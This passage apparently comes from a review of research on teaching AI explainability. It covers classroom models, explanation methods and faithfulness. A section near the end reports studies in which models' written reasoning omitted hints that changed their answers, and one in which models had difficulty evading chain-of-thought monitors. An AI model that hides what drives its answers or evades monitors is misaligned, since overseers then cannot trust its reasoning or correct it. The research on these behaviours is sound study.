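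Millar tried the app in one lesson with seven students in Year 12 and another with 17 in Year 10. Before and after each lesson, the students explained in writing how a computer recognizes objects, and the researchers sorted the answers into four levels. In the younger class, 11 of 15 questionnaires showed improvement. Neither class had a comparison group.

In *LLMs Unplugged* (2026), students build a bigram language model without a computer by taking a page from a children's book and tallying in a grid which word follows which. If the text is "the cat sat on the mat and the cat ran", "the" is followed by "cat" twice and "mat" once, so a student who has just written "the" could roll a die and write "cat" for 1 to 4 and "mat" for 5 or 6. After "cat", "sat" and "ran" are equally likely. One possible result is "the cat sat on the cat ran", a fluent-looking mistake that does not occur in the text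 and was produced without faulty code or a failed search.

They then use printed booklets of tallies from texts of 5,000 to 10,000 words, and may try to guess which text a booklet came from. The booklets introduce the idea that a company trains a model once and many people use it afterwards.

Other students have trained small versions of real language models. In *Demystifying AI/ML*, a two-week workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, 16 teenagers built models with nanoGPT, a compact program for training transformers, and examined systems such as ChatGPT. On days 1, 5 and 10, they sorted cards to show how they thought AI worked. At first they described inputs and outputs, but later they said more about the process in between. Pope and Tedre's students chose the text and the size of the model for a small transformer and watched it train in a browser. They named fewer misconceptions afterward.

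Both projects show students a transformer's data and workflow, and its training as it happens. The parameters remain unreadable. Building a language model teaches students where its behaviour comes from, but it doesn't let them find out why the model produced a particular word.

### From a small model to a large one

A student who understands a decision tree with three questions will still spend far more time with chatbots than with decision trees. The value of a small model in class therefore depends on transfer, which means applying what one has learned in one situation to another.

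The studies give little reason to assume that students can apply what they learn about one model to another. All ten children who labelled and tested gestures could explain why their own recognizer needed examples of other movements, but only three said the same of the tennis recognizer, which worked the same way. The ninth-graders learned from images and improved mainly on questions about text. The students who used the satellite app rated their understanding highly but felt less sure that they could apply it elsewhere. None of these studies tested whether students who had worked through a small model could predict a large model's behaviour better than students who hadn't.

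Each small model also has features that a large network lacks, and a student may carry those over too.

| Small model | What also holds for a large neural network | What a student might wrongly carry over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | Training builds the model by reducing mistakes on examples | The finished model is a list of readable rules |
| k-nearest neighbours | Results depend on which examples people collected | The model keeps the examples and compares new cases with them |
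| Bigram table | The program picks each word partly by chance, using patterns from its training text | Only the previous word matters |
| Single neuron | The arithmetic, and the way one training step changes the weights | Every weight belongs to an input with a name |

The entry for k-nearest neighbours should worry teachers most. The method is a popular choice for showing how a model works inside because students can follow every step, but they see only a store of examples. A class that studied only this method could conclude that neural networks also store examples, the same belief that persisted in the German workshop.

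The bigram table misleads in a different way. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a bigram model uses only the word "is" to predict the next word. Claude 3.5 Haiku used "Dallas" to infer Texas, and then Texas to infer Austin. A student who thinks of a chatbot as a very large bigram table would have trouble explaining that.

Teachers can reduce the risk by having students work with two small models and asking what the models have in common. Students who have used both a decision tree and k-nearest neighbours know that some learned models keep their examples and others don't, so they can ask which kind a new system is. A small model can also show students when a model stops being readable. If they calculate the message filter's scores with the names of its three words covered, they face much the same problem with four parameters as researchers face with billions in a large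 network.

An experiment with three classes could test whether looking inside a small model helps students understand a large one. All three classes would train the same image classifier. One would then spend an hour building a decision tree, another working through a neuron by hand, and the third improving the classifier's data. Afterwards, all the students would predict how an unfamiliar large model behaves, for example whether it would still work if someone deleted its training photos, and give their reasons. If the first two classes did no better than the third, teachers could reasonably spend the hour on data.

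## Whether explanations help people predict a model

Students who can't follow how a large model works can still read an explanation of one of its outputs. Software can produce a post-hoc explanation for almost any classifier, for example by colouring the parts of a photo that contributed most to the label. Many explanations look convincing, but whether they help depends on what counts as understanding a model, and studies have often measured something other than understanding, such as whether people liked the explanation.

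### Prediction as a test of understanding

By one definition, which a teacher can test, a person understands a model to the extent that they can predict its output on new cases and notice when the output is wrong. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) uses two prediction tasks adapted from a proposal by Doshi-Velez and Kim. In *forward simulation*, a person sees an input and predicts the output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person sees an input and its output, then predicts the output for an edited version of the input. Unlike Lipton's simulatability, neither task requires the person to work through the model's calculation.

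How well a student predicts a model depends partly on which cases are in the test. The cat-and-dog classifier described earlier labelled 92% of its test photos correctly, so a student who knows nothing about it can predict 92% of those labels by naming the animal in each photo. If the student is instead given a set of photos in which the classifier gets half wrong, naming the animal predicts only half of the labels, and the student needs to know something about the classifier to do better.

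A person can predict a model well with the wrong idea of how it works, as the modular addition network shows. Poor predictions are more informative, because they show that the person can't yet use whatever they have learned about the model.

An explanation can increase people's trust, their satisfaction, or their feeling that they understand a model, without improving their predictions of what it will do. Trust here means willingness to rely on the model's output, and satisfaction means liking the explanation or the product.

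### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed how unreliable the feeling of understanding can be. In their study, as described in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Then they rated their understanding again.

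People rated their own understanding lower after they tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

People may confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a speaker, and wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. A student who has trained a classifier in Teachable Machine knows which buttons to press, and could mistake that for knowing how the classifier works.

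Learners seem especially likely to overestimate how well they understand something when someone explains it to them, according to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may think they already know things that they could easily look up or ask an AI about.

### Scores, counterfactuals and heat maps

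A feature-importance score measures how far one input pushed the output up or down. For the learned message filter, a reader can calculate the scores by multiplying each count by its weight. With the weights from before the training step, the pizza message gives:

| Part of the message | Contribution to the score |
| --- | --- |
| "free", twice | +1.6 |
| "prize", once | +1.5 |
| "meeting", once | −2.0 |
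| Bias | −0.5 |
| Total | 0.6, so "junk" |

For a model too complicated to read this way, a method called LIME estimates the contributions. It makes many small changes to the input, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple weighted sum to them. The sum describes the model's behaviour only near that input.

A counterfactual is a changed input that gets a different output. If the sender of the pizza message deletes one "free", the score falls to −0.2 and the filter lets the message through. The user now knows one change that would have been enough. But they might also wrongly conclude that a single "free" is always safe. A message with one "free" and neither of the other words scores 0.3, and the filter blocks it.

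A heat map shows feature importance for the regions of an image. Suppose a network labels a photo of a pen on a wooden table as "cup". It computes a "cup" score for each quarter of the photo and averages the four. The two quarters that show only the table score 3 and 2, and the two with the pen score 0 and −1, for an average of 1. The heat map colours the table most strongly. If the map matches the computation, the user learns where the evidence for "cup" came from, but not whether the wood's colour, its grain or the edge of the table mattered.

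### Confident lenders

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion of explanatory depth in people who read feature-importance scores. Participants played private lenders and studied a table of loan requests. Each request came with a model's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment, and coloured cells showed how far each detail of the request had moved that estimate from the average of 32%. For one applicant, having three or more dependants lowered the estimate by 7 percentage points. The model was a random forest of 100 decision trees that vote.

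The 107 online participants rated their understanding at 4.33 out of 7 after seeing only the model's estimates, and at 4.75 after exploring the explanations. They then answered eight questions about what the model would predict and got 2.66 right on average, compared with about 1.9 expected from guessing. Another 40 people, who worked with a researcher present, averaged 2.85.

Taking the test did not make people less confident. In the online group, the average rating was still 4.63 after the eight questions. It dropped only when people saw their results, to 3.64, which was below their average rating before they had seen any explanation. In the supervised group, ratings had already fallen once, from 4.60 to 3.95, when people had to write down how the model worked.

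Nobody took the test without explanations, so the study can't show whether the explanations improved predictions a little or not at all. It does show that people overestimated how much they had learned, and that most changed their minds only after seeing their mistakes.

Part of the difficulty comes from the scores. Chromik and colleagues used Shapley values, which give each input a share of the gap between a model's average output and its output for one case. The calculation starts from the average, reveals the inputs one at a time and records how each one changes the expected output. It then averages each input's changes over every possible order.

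The staircase light is a small example. Over the four settings of its two switches, the average output is 0.5. Suppose both switches are up, so the light is off. Learning that one switch is up leaves the average at 0.5, because the other is equally likely to be up or down. Learning that the other is also up lowers it to 0. Averaged over the two orders in which the switches can be learned, each gets −0.25. If only the first switch is up, the light is on and each switch gets +0.25. The first switch is up in both cases, but its value is negative in one and positive in the other, so someone who has seen only one of these explanations will probably get the other case wrong. The inputs to a random forest can interact in the same way.

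### Which explanations improved predictions

Hase and Bansal designed their experiment to separate the effect of explanations from the effect of seeing examples. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples of a model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. Then they studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new cases again. The counterfactual test also had a round without explanations and a round with them. The model was wrong on half of the cases, so students couldn't reliably predict its output by working out the right answer.

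Thirty-two undergraduates, all with some background in computer science or statistics, gave 2,166 responses. One model predicted whether a sentence from a film review was positive, and the other whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. Before seeing explanations, students correctly predicted about 63% of the outputs for reviews and 71% for incomes. The table shows how much their accuracy changed, in percentage points, after they saw explanations.

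| Explanation | Film reviews | Incomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIME: a weight for each of five words or details | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchor: a rule under which the output will probably stay the same | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Prototype: the most similar known example | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary: edits that lead to a different output | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Only LIME's improvement on incomes was statistically significant. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test instead, prototypes improved counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points, and nothing else had a clear effect. Even these two results are somewhat uncertain, because the analysis makes 20 comparisons, and about one would be expected to pass the usual threshold by luck if no explanation helped. The margins of error are also around 10 points, so the experiment may have missed improvements from some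 of the other methods.

One test sentence shows how an explanation can fail. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Replacing "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid" made the rating negative. According to the Anchor explanation, the word "bittersweet" was enough for a positive rating, but that doesn't help predict the rating once the word is gone. The LIME explanation had a starting value of 0.91 and five words with weights below 0.04, so changing three of them should have made almost no difference. After seeing explanations, students got 7 of 13 predictions right.

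The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. On the income data, the combined explanation got the second-highest rating, 5.1 out of 7, but improved the accuracy of students' predictions by only a third of a percentage point.

These models were small (the one for incomes had two hidden layers of 50 neurons each), but the same kind of test works for current models. Karvonen and colleagues' 2026 experiment with AI agents was a version of counterfactual simulation, and access to a model's activations didn't help.

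### Clear models and missed mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) found, as expected, that a simple model people can read is easier to predict than a hidden one. However, being able to read the model did not help people notice its mistakes.

In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, but the model used either two details or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. The two-detail model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. People who could see those two weights predicted the model's prices best. Yet on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-detail model with hidden weights. Following the predictions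 would have made their own estimates more accurate.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added 1,050,000 dollars for the bathrooms, far too much for a home that sleeps one or two people. Participants who could see the model's weights stayed closer to its inflated price than those who couldn't, even though the weights showed how much the bathrooms added. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to ordinary American levels, gave the same result.

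In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimate for each apartment before they knew there would be a model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, some participants saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who didn't see it, people who could see the weights did worse again. The message improved everyone's estimates, and the gap between the groups was no longer significant. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the visible numbers drew people's attention away from the apartment.

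In the first two experiments, participants also had to guess the model's price before giving their own, so those who could predict it well may have stuck to a figure that was too high. But the fourth experiment left out that step and the effect remained, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Readable models can still help people find mistakes. The researchers designed the three-bathroom apartment by looking at the weight for bathrooms and asking where the model would go wrong. They were searching for a failure, whereas the participants were estimating prices. A teacher could have students write down their own answer before they see a model's and, as a separate task, find an input that the model will get wrong.

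### How much an explanation should contain

Explanations of complicated models usually leave things out or simplify them. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes these two problems by calling an explanation *complete* to the extent that it covers the whole system, and *sound* to the extent that everything in it is true of the system.

They built a music recommender that found listeners with similar tastes and then used 100 decision trees to choose songs. Seventeen people without a computer science background listened to its recommendations and read explanations on paper. The most sound version showed a sample of the actual trees. The least sound version replaced the trees with one question about a feature of the song, such as its loudness. The more complete versions showed more of the similar listeners and included a diagram of the whole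 process.

Three of the four highest scores came from people whose explanations were high in both soundness and completeness, although the researchers had expected medium levels of both to work best. People who got sound but incomplete explanations were among the lowest scorers, perhaps because they spent their time on the complicated trees and had little other information to relate them to. Every participant at some point thought the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they all had a full list of its inputs.

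Each group had only four or five people, so these results are leads for further research more than findings. The study also scored understanding by counting people's correct statements minus their incorrect ones, and nobody had to predict which song the recommender would choose next. It still helps separate understanding from trust. People with complete but unsound explanations had the second-highest average score for understanding but trusted their explanations least. They had some reason for distrust, because the explanations used a single question in place of 100 trees.

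*How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) found that people who could open a detailed explanation step by step took in much more of it than people who got a summary, without reporting much more mental effort. People who got all the detail at once did not consistently write better critiques of the system than those who got a summary. Users found summaries comfortable, but comfort was a poor indicator of whether an explanation was adequate. The study measured critiques, so it is an open question whether gradual detail also helps people predict a model.

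### Fooling a classifier in class

*Breakable Machine* (Hilke, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes a classroom game in which students aged 10 to 15 try to fool an image classifier. The teacher picks a label, such as "doctor" or "bear", and the students use clothes, props and lighting to make the classifier assign it to them with a high score. A screen at the front shows the best attempts. The teacher can also let students look through the training photos and switch on a heat map, which the software builds from the network's separate results for each square of a 7 × 7 grid.

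In one example, the classifier labels an empty drinking glass "astronaut" with high confidence. The heat map shows which part of the picture produced the label, and the reason may be that every astronaut in the training photos has a round glass visor. Neither the heat map nor the photos prove this, but students could test it by holding up a square glass and a round plate.

The game is a good way to show that a high score can be wrong, but nobody has yet established what students learn from the heat maps. The 2025 paper is, in its own words, "non-empirical", and Hilke and colleagues left the evaluation of learning outcomes to future work in the version they published in 2026. The game measures only each player's highest score, which is weak evidence of understanding because a student can reach 95% by luck or by borrowing the prop that worked for a classmate.

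The game would become a prediction test if each student wrote down, before holding up an object, whether the classifier will give it the label. If half of the class played with the heat map and half without, the teacher could compare how often each group was right. Students may first need practice in reading the heat map. Cinca, Costanza and colleagues (2025), in *What are they not telling me?*, found that interpreting visualizations was one of the difficulties for 20 adults new to machine learning, most of whom had postgraduate degrees.

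Heat maps could also help students notice bias. *Using Explainability to Help Children Understand Gender Bias in AI* (Melsión, Torre and colleagues, 2021) proposes a teaching platform that uses Grad-CAM, a common method for making heat maps, because earlier research had found that students struggle to grasp gender bias. Suppose a classifier has learned to tell doctors from nurses using photos in which nearly all the nurses are women. A heat map that is brightest over people's hair, rather than their uniforms or equipment, would give students a reason to suspect that the classifier relies on gender. They could then predict its label for a man in a nurse's uniform and check. A student who only says afterwards that AI can be biased may still be unable to predict which photos this classifier will get wrong.

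### A survey of attitudes

In *A Computing Education Perspective on AI Explainability*, Issa and Romeike (2026) argue that computing teachers are well placed to explain AI systems to the people who use them. They prepared four kinds of material for PapagAI, a tool that gives students feedback on reflective writing: short units on the techniques behind the tool, a "glass-box" map of how its parts fit together, an overview of how data moves through it, and cards on its limits and the ethical issues. About 200 undergraduates used the tool in a course on digital and AI literacy, but the survey results come from a sample of 18.

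The paper says that the surveys were meant to capture how clear the explanations were and whether students understood the system better. But none of the nine statements it prints asks about either. These are typical:

| Statement, shortened | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I would use such a tool to reflect on my classroom experience | 45.5% | 66.7% |
| AI knowledge will be useful in my profession | 12.1% | 40.0% |
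| I fear I may communicate with an AI system without realizing it | 65.1% | 41.1% |
| I fear AI could violate privacy and data protection rights | 60.0% | 75.0% |

The survey statements cover students' intentions, hopes and fears, and a student could change their mind about all of them without learning anything about how PapagAI judges writing. Issa and Romeike interpret the fall in some fears as a sign of greater trust and the rise in others as a possible sign of greater awareness. Either interpretation may be right, but if rises and falls both count in favour of the materials, the survey can't provide evidence against them.

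A yes-or-no count among 18 or fewer people can't produce 12.1%, so more students may have answered the first survey than the second, unless the researchers calculated the figures another way. If the groups differed, some of the changes may only reflect who replied. The study also had no comparison group of students who used PapagAI without the materials.

Issa and Romeike present the survey as an illustration of their framework, and the survey's weaknesses don't show that the materials failed. The map of the system might well help students predict its feedback. To find out, a teacher could give students two versions of a paragraph, one with more emotional language and one with more analysis, and ask which one PapagAI will score higher for reflective depth. Students could answer one set of these questions before seeing the map and a new set afterwards, then run the paragraphs through the tool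 to check their predictions.

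## Simplified explanations and faithful ones

A teacher and a researcher might judge the same explanation by different standards. If a teacher tells a class that an image classifier "looks for whiskers", a researcher might ask how the teacher knows that whiskers affect the network at all, while the teacher might defend the sentence because it gets students thinking about the training photos.

Issa and Romeike define the teacher's aim as *understandability*, a user's ability to form accurate and meaningful mental models of a system in the setting where they use it. They distinguish this from model-level explainability. A teacher can leave out a lot of detail and still achieve understandability.

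Interpretability researchers want explanations to be *faithful*, meaning that they closely match what the model computed. They test this by intervening in the model. If an explanation attributes an output to a component, changing that component should change the output in the way the explanation implies.

### Matching outputs and matching the computation

Hooshyar, Šír and colleagues (2025), in *Towards responsible AI for education*, use the related word "fidelity" for how well an explanation matches a model's behaviour. They warn that explanations without it may misrepresent how the model reached its decision. But an explanation can match the behaviour and still misdescribe the process, as the line `(a + b) % 113` does for the addition network.

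For most purposes, that line is also the most useful explanation of the network. A printout of every multiplication behind one sum would be perfectly faithful, but almost nobody could learn anything from it. Some explanations are both faithful and useful, such as "the word 'meeting' lowers the junk score" for the learned message filter.

Researchers can also mistake what a network contains for what it uses. In the lecture notes *Interpretability*, Minneker (2026) expects students to distinguish probing evidence from patching evidence. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some fact from a model's activations. In patching, they copy an activation from one run into another and see whether the output changes.

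Suppose the weight leading out of h₂ in the staircase network is 0, so that the network only counts the switches that are up. The neuron h₂ still has the value 1 when both switches are up and 0 otherwise, so a probe could detect "both up" without error, even though the network doesn't use h₂ to compute its output. If a researcher takes a run with one switch up and changes h₂ from 0 to 1, the output stays at 1. In the original network, which does use h₂, with a weight of −2, the same change would move the output from 1 to −1.

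### Explanatory models as a goal

Lukas Höper and Carsten Schulte, who study computing education at Paderborn University, want schools to teach simplified models as goals in their own right. *Learning an Explanatory Model of Data-Driven Technologies can Lead to Empowered Behavior* (Höper, Schulte and Mühling, 2024) compares these "explanatory models" with notional machines. In the paper's account, teachers use a notional machine until students understand how programs really behave, whereas students are supposed to keep an explanatory model.

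Winkelnkemper, Höper and Schulte (2024), in *ARIadne*, take up Mark Guzdial's complaint that most computing classes treat everyone as a future computer scientist, although few students will become one. The rest need a simplified model they can apply to products that nobody has invented yet. Other subjects already teach simplified models, such as Niels Bohr's model of the atom, which leaves a lot out but helps learners make sense of many chemical reactions.

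Students also need to know some things that they can't find in the mechanism. Winkelnkemper and colleagues distinguish a product's architecture, meaning how it works inside, from its relevance, which includes what people use it for and how it affects them. They imagine aliens who find human technology after all the humans have gone. The aliens could take everything apart and still struggle to work out what much of it was for. Likewise, a student who had a complete account of a film recommender's parameters would not learn from it why the company wants to know what she watches.

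An explanatory model also has to be short enough for people to remember while they are using an app. Höper's (2025) dissertation on data awareness, *Entwicklung und Evaluation des Konzepts Datenbewusstsein für informatische Bildung*, describes a "Halt-Stopp-Moment", in which someone pauses while using an app to think about how it uses data. An unexpectedly personal recommendation might prompt one. Höper doesn't expect people to pause every time, which would be exhausting, and points out that someone who doesn't know that apps collect data may never see a reason to stop.

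The one that Höper and colleagues teach has three parts:

- Products collect some data explicitly, such as a film rating, and some implicitly, such as a record of what the user watched.
- They process the data into models of their users, which they use to predict preferences.
- They do this for a primary purpose that the user can see, such as recommending films, and for secondary purposes that are often hidden, such as targeted advertising.

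In the teaching unit, students explore a small film recommender in Python, debate a paywall that would depend on each viewer's predicted tastes, and then analyse apps they use. Ninety-three students in six German and Swiss classes took it over six to eight lessons and answered a questionnaire before and after. Their understanding improved, as did their intention to examine the apps they use and their reports of doing so. Their motivation did not increase significantly.

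The study had no comparison group. The questions on understanding also covered the explanatory model itself, so a good score means a student has learned the model, whether or not it describes a particular app correctly. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Research insights to help learners develop data awareness*, a report on a seminar by Höper and Schulte, notes that researchers still need to find out whether such models are correct and how useful they are.

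This model is fairly easy to defend because its main flaw is that it omits the parameters, and it contains nothing false about them. Teachers also use simplifications that are false if taken literally, and those need a different defence.

### Whether a false explanation can give understanding

Philosophers of science call a deliberate distortion in a model an idealization. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), Will Fleisher uses the idea to defend post-hoc explanations such as LIME. Critics call these explanations rationalizations, because the method that produces them works quite differently from the network it is supposed to explain. Fleisher's reply runs roughly like this:

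1. The point of explaining a system is to help someone understand it.
2. People can gain real understanding from a model that misrepresents its target.
3. Such a model helps because it distorts only things that make little difference to the pattern of interest.
4. A post-hoc explanation can be related to a network in the same way.
5. So an explanation is not a mere rationalization just because it works differently from the network.

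The standard example for premises 2 and 3 is the ideal gas law, which treats molecules as points that do not attract each other. Real molecules take up space and attract each other, yet the law correctly implies that halving the volume of ordinary air at a steady temperature will roughly double its pressure. Someone who grasps this surely understands something about air.

Premise 4 is the doubtful one. Physicists know that the law fails at high pressures and close to the point where a gas turns into liquid, and they know why. Users of a post-hoc explanation often don't know where it fails or why. Suppose both staircase switches are up and the light is off. A local explanation might be that each raised switch is keeping the light off. That correctly implies that lowering either switch alone will turn the light on, but someone who relied on it would wrongly expect lowering both to do the same.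 Such a limit is much harder to find when the input is 12,288 pixel values instead of two switches.

Emily Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) often appears beside Fleisher's paper, but its conclusion is about what people can learn about the world from an opaque model. Sullivan starts from the premise that people can learn from a model without knowing how it is implemented. For instance, readers don't need to know how the code of Thomas Schelling's simulation stores the grid to learn how mild preferences about neighbours could produce strong segregation. Sullivan also holds that understanding depends on how much evidence connects the model to the world, and calls a shortage of such evidence "link uncertainty". If a neural network's opacity is a matter of implementation, it need not stop people from learning about the world. A network that classifies skin lesions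 can add to what doctors understand about skin cancer, because independent evidence already connects a lesion's appearance with disease.

This helps a class that wants to use a network to learn about skin or cats. It helps little with the teacher's sentence about whiskers, which is a claim about the network. Sullivan addresses explanations of networks in a later paper, *SIDEs* (2024), arguing that falsehood is not a fault in itself, but that researchers have to check whether a distortion is a successful idealization or a deceptive one. Sullivan finds that leading feature-importance and counterfactual methods fall short by that test.

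### Rudin's case for transparent models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that if an explanation agreed with a black box model in every case, people could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation of a model that people still need must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it disagrees with the model in a tenth of cases and users can't tell which ones, they have little reason to trust it in any particular case.

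Rudin would rather people used a transparent model from the start, and disputes the common belief that this reduces accuracy. For example, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted whether people would be arrested again about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts have used. Hooshyar and colleagues give the same advice for education, where software may estimate a pupil's risk of failing. They favour systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules.

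The addition network fits the beginning of Rudin's argument well, because the line of Python can replace it. But Rudin's preference for transparent models applies only where one performs comparably, and Rudin claims comparable accuracy mainly for data whose inputs already have meanings, such as age or number of offences. Nobody has a list of three rules that recognizes cats in photos. A teacher who chooses the model for a lesson can follow Rudin's advice, but a class with questions about a chatbot has no transparent substitute for it.

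Fleisher and Rudin disagree about whether falsehood in an explanation matters in itself. They could agree that a simplification is dangerous when its users don't know where it fails. A teacher can reduce that danger by adding a few words, such as "It works like this, except when..."

### Heat maps that ignored the parameters

An explanation can also fail by not depending on the model, and no idealization would excuse that. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this failure by replacing a trained image classifier's learned parameters with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heat map that explains the network should change a great deal.

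When the researchers randomized the higher layers, maps from some methods changed, but maps from others, including guided backpropagation, barely did. Those maps still outlined the bird or the dog in the photo, much as a program that only detects edges would. People had found them convincing because the outlines were in sensible places, but the outlines came largely from the photo.

Grad-CAM, the method used in the teaching platform on gender bias, passed the check. The check can expose a bad method, but a map of pure noise that changed with every parameter would also pass, so passing doesn't show that a method is good.

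### Whether written reasoning is faithful

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a student could easily mistake that text for a record of the computation, which it may not be. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the 1 in an addition problem, but it had computed the sum another way. It gave that explanation after answering, so the example is only indirect evidence about reasoning written beforehand.

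*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested whether the reasoning a model writes before answering reveals what influenced the answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently influenced by the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%, so a student reading the reasoning to find out why a model had switched would usually have missed the cause.

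The hints were artificial, but in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without them. They asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Sometimes a model answered "yes" to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini, a small model, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. A model that looks very unfaithful in one test can therefore look almost perfect in another.

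The difficulty of the task also matters. A model can use a hint without writing anything down, but it may need to write out the steps of a long calculation. Emmons and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, found that models had trouble hiding what they were doing when they needed to write out their reasoning. This safeguard weakens as models get better at solving problems without writing out the steps.

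Researchers have also studied what models can report about themselves. In October 2025, Anthropic researchers announced evidence in the *Transformer Circuits Thread* that language models can introspect on their internal states. They added a concept's activation pattern to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model identified the concept about a fifth of the time. In July 2026, the same team reported that Claude has a small set of representations it can report on and reason with, on top of much more automatic processing, according to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread* feed, which relays the team's announcements. If that is right, a model could describe everything it has access to and still leave out most of its computation.

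A model's written reasoning is therefore evidence about the model, but the quality of that evidence varies. A class can treat the reasoning as a hypothesis and test it, for example by removing the hint and asking the model again.

### Three sentences a teacher might say

A student who believes that the cat-and-dog classifier "looks for whiskers" will expect it to do worse when someone covers a cat's whiskers, and that may well be correct. But the student will not expect it to mislabel half of all black cats, because their whiskers are as long as any other cat's. Whiskers also don't explain how the classifier tells the two animals apart, since dogs have them too.

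Whether it is faithful to say that a cat-and-dog classifier "looks for whiskers" depends on the network. A class could cover the whiskers in 50 cat photos, then cover an equally large patch of fur in the same photos, and compare the classifier's answers. If only covering the whiskers makes a difference, the explanation has some support. For stronger evidence, researchers would have to find the neurons that respond to whiskers and switch them off. Training the classifier again on other photos could make the explanation false. A longer but much safer explanation is "It picks up on whatever separated the cats from the dogs in our photos, and whiskers may be part of that."

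**"It predicts the next word."** This is a faithful description of a language model's output step, except that the model may predict a piece of a word rather than a whole one. Students who know this can predict that a chatbot may give different answers to the same question and that it can produce fluent nonsense.

Saying that a language model predicts the next word describes its output but doesn't explain how the model chooses it. Many students will wrongly conclude that the model considers only the last few words, or that it can't prepare for anything further ahead, even though Claude 3.5 Haiku planned its rhymes in advance. The word "predicts" can also mislead. Companies train chatbots further to give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly, so the likeliest next word is no longer simply the one that would usually follow in a book or on a website.

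**"It compares the picture with stored ones."** For k-nearest neighbours this is both useful and faithful.

A familiar misconception is that a neural network classifier stores its training photos and compares each new photo with them. This still leads to some good predictions. A student who believes it will expect better results on photos that resemble the training examples and will want those examples to be varied. But the student will also wrongly expect the classifier to need its training photos after training and to slow down as the collection grows. The explanation might be an acceptable simplification in a lesson on collecting data, but it is a bad one in a lesson on privacy, where a student could conclude that deleting a photo removes its influence on the model. A teacher can keep the good predictions by saying that training used the pictures to adjust the model's numbers, and that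 the finished model uses only the numbers.

### What each community has borrowed

Educators have taken up explanation methods as something to teach. In *A research-led framework for teaching about models in AI and data science*, the Raspberry Pi Foundation recommends that students working with opaque models learn post-hoc methods, such as changing the input to see how the output changes. LIME automates much the same procedure. In *Teaching about AI explainability*, the Foundation argues that students should learn about explainability because models may reject their job applications or decide their exam results. University courses, however, prepare students to apply models but pay much less attention to techniques for explaining them, according to *Explainability in machine learning* (2025). Hooshyar and colleagues also borrow a standard from explainability research when they criticize educational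 software for explanations that lack fidelity.

Borrowing in the other direction happens mainly in research on explaining AI to users, which is a different field from the reverse engineering of circuits. Schaffer, Terfloth and colleagues (2024) studied how people explain technology to each other, using the same distinction between architecture and relevance as *ARIadne*. Schulte worked on both this study and *ARIadne*. The explainers at first assumed that their listeners cared mostly about relevance, and only later that they were interested in architecture too. They often stopped explaining even though they thought the listener still had gaps in their knowledge. Schaffer and colleagues draw on these findings for systems that adapt their explanations to the user.

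*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023) treats an explanation as something the explainer and the listener build together, with a goal that depends on the situation. One of its examples is teaching a programming concept to a novice. The human explainers stopped before their explanations were complete. An AI system designed this way might do the same, and its users would then need to know what it had left out.
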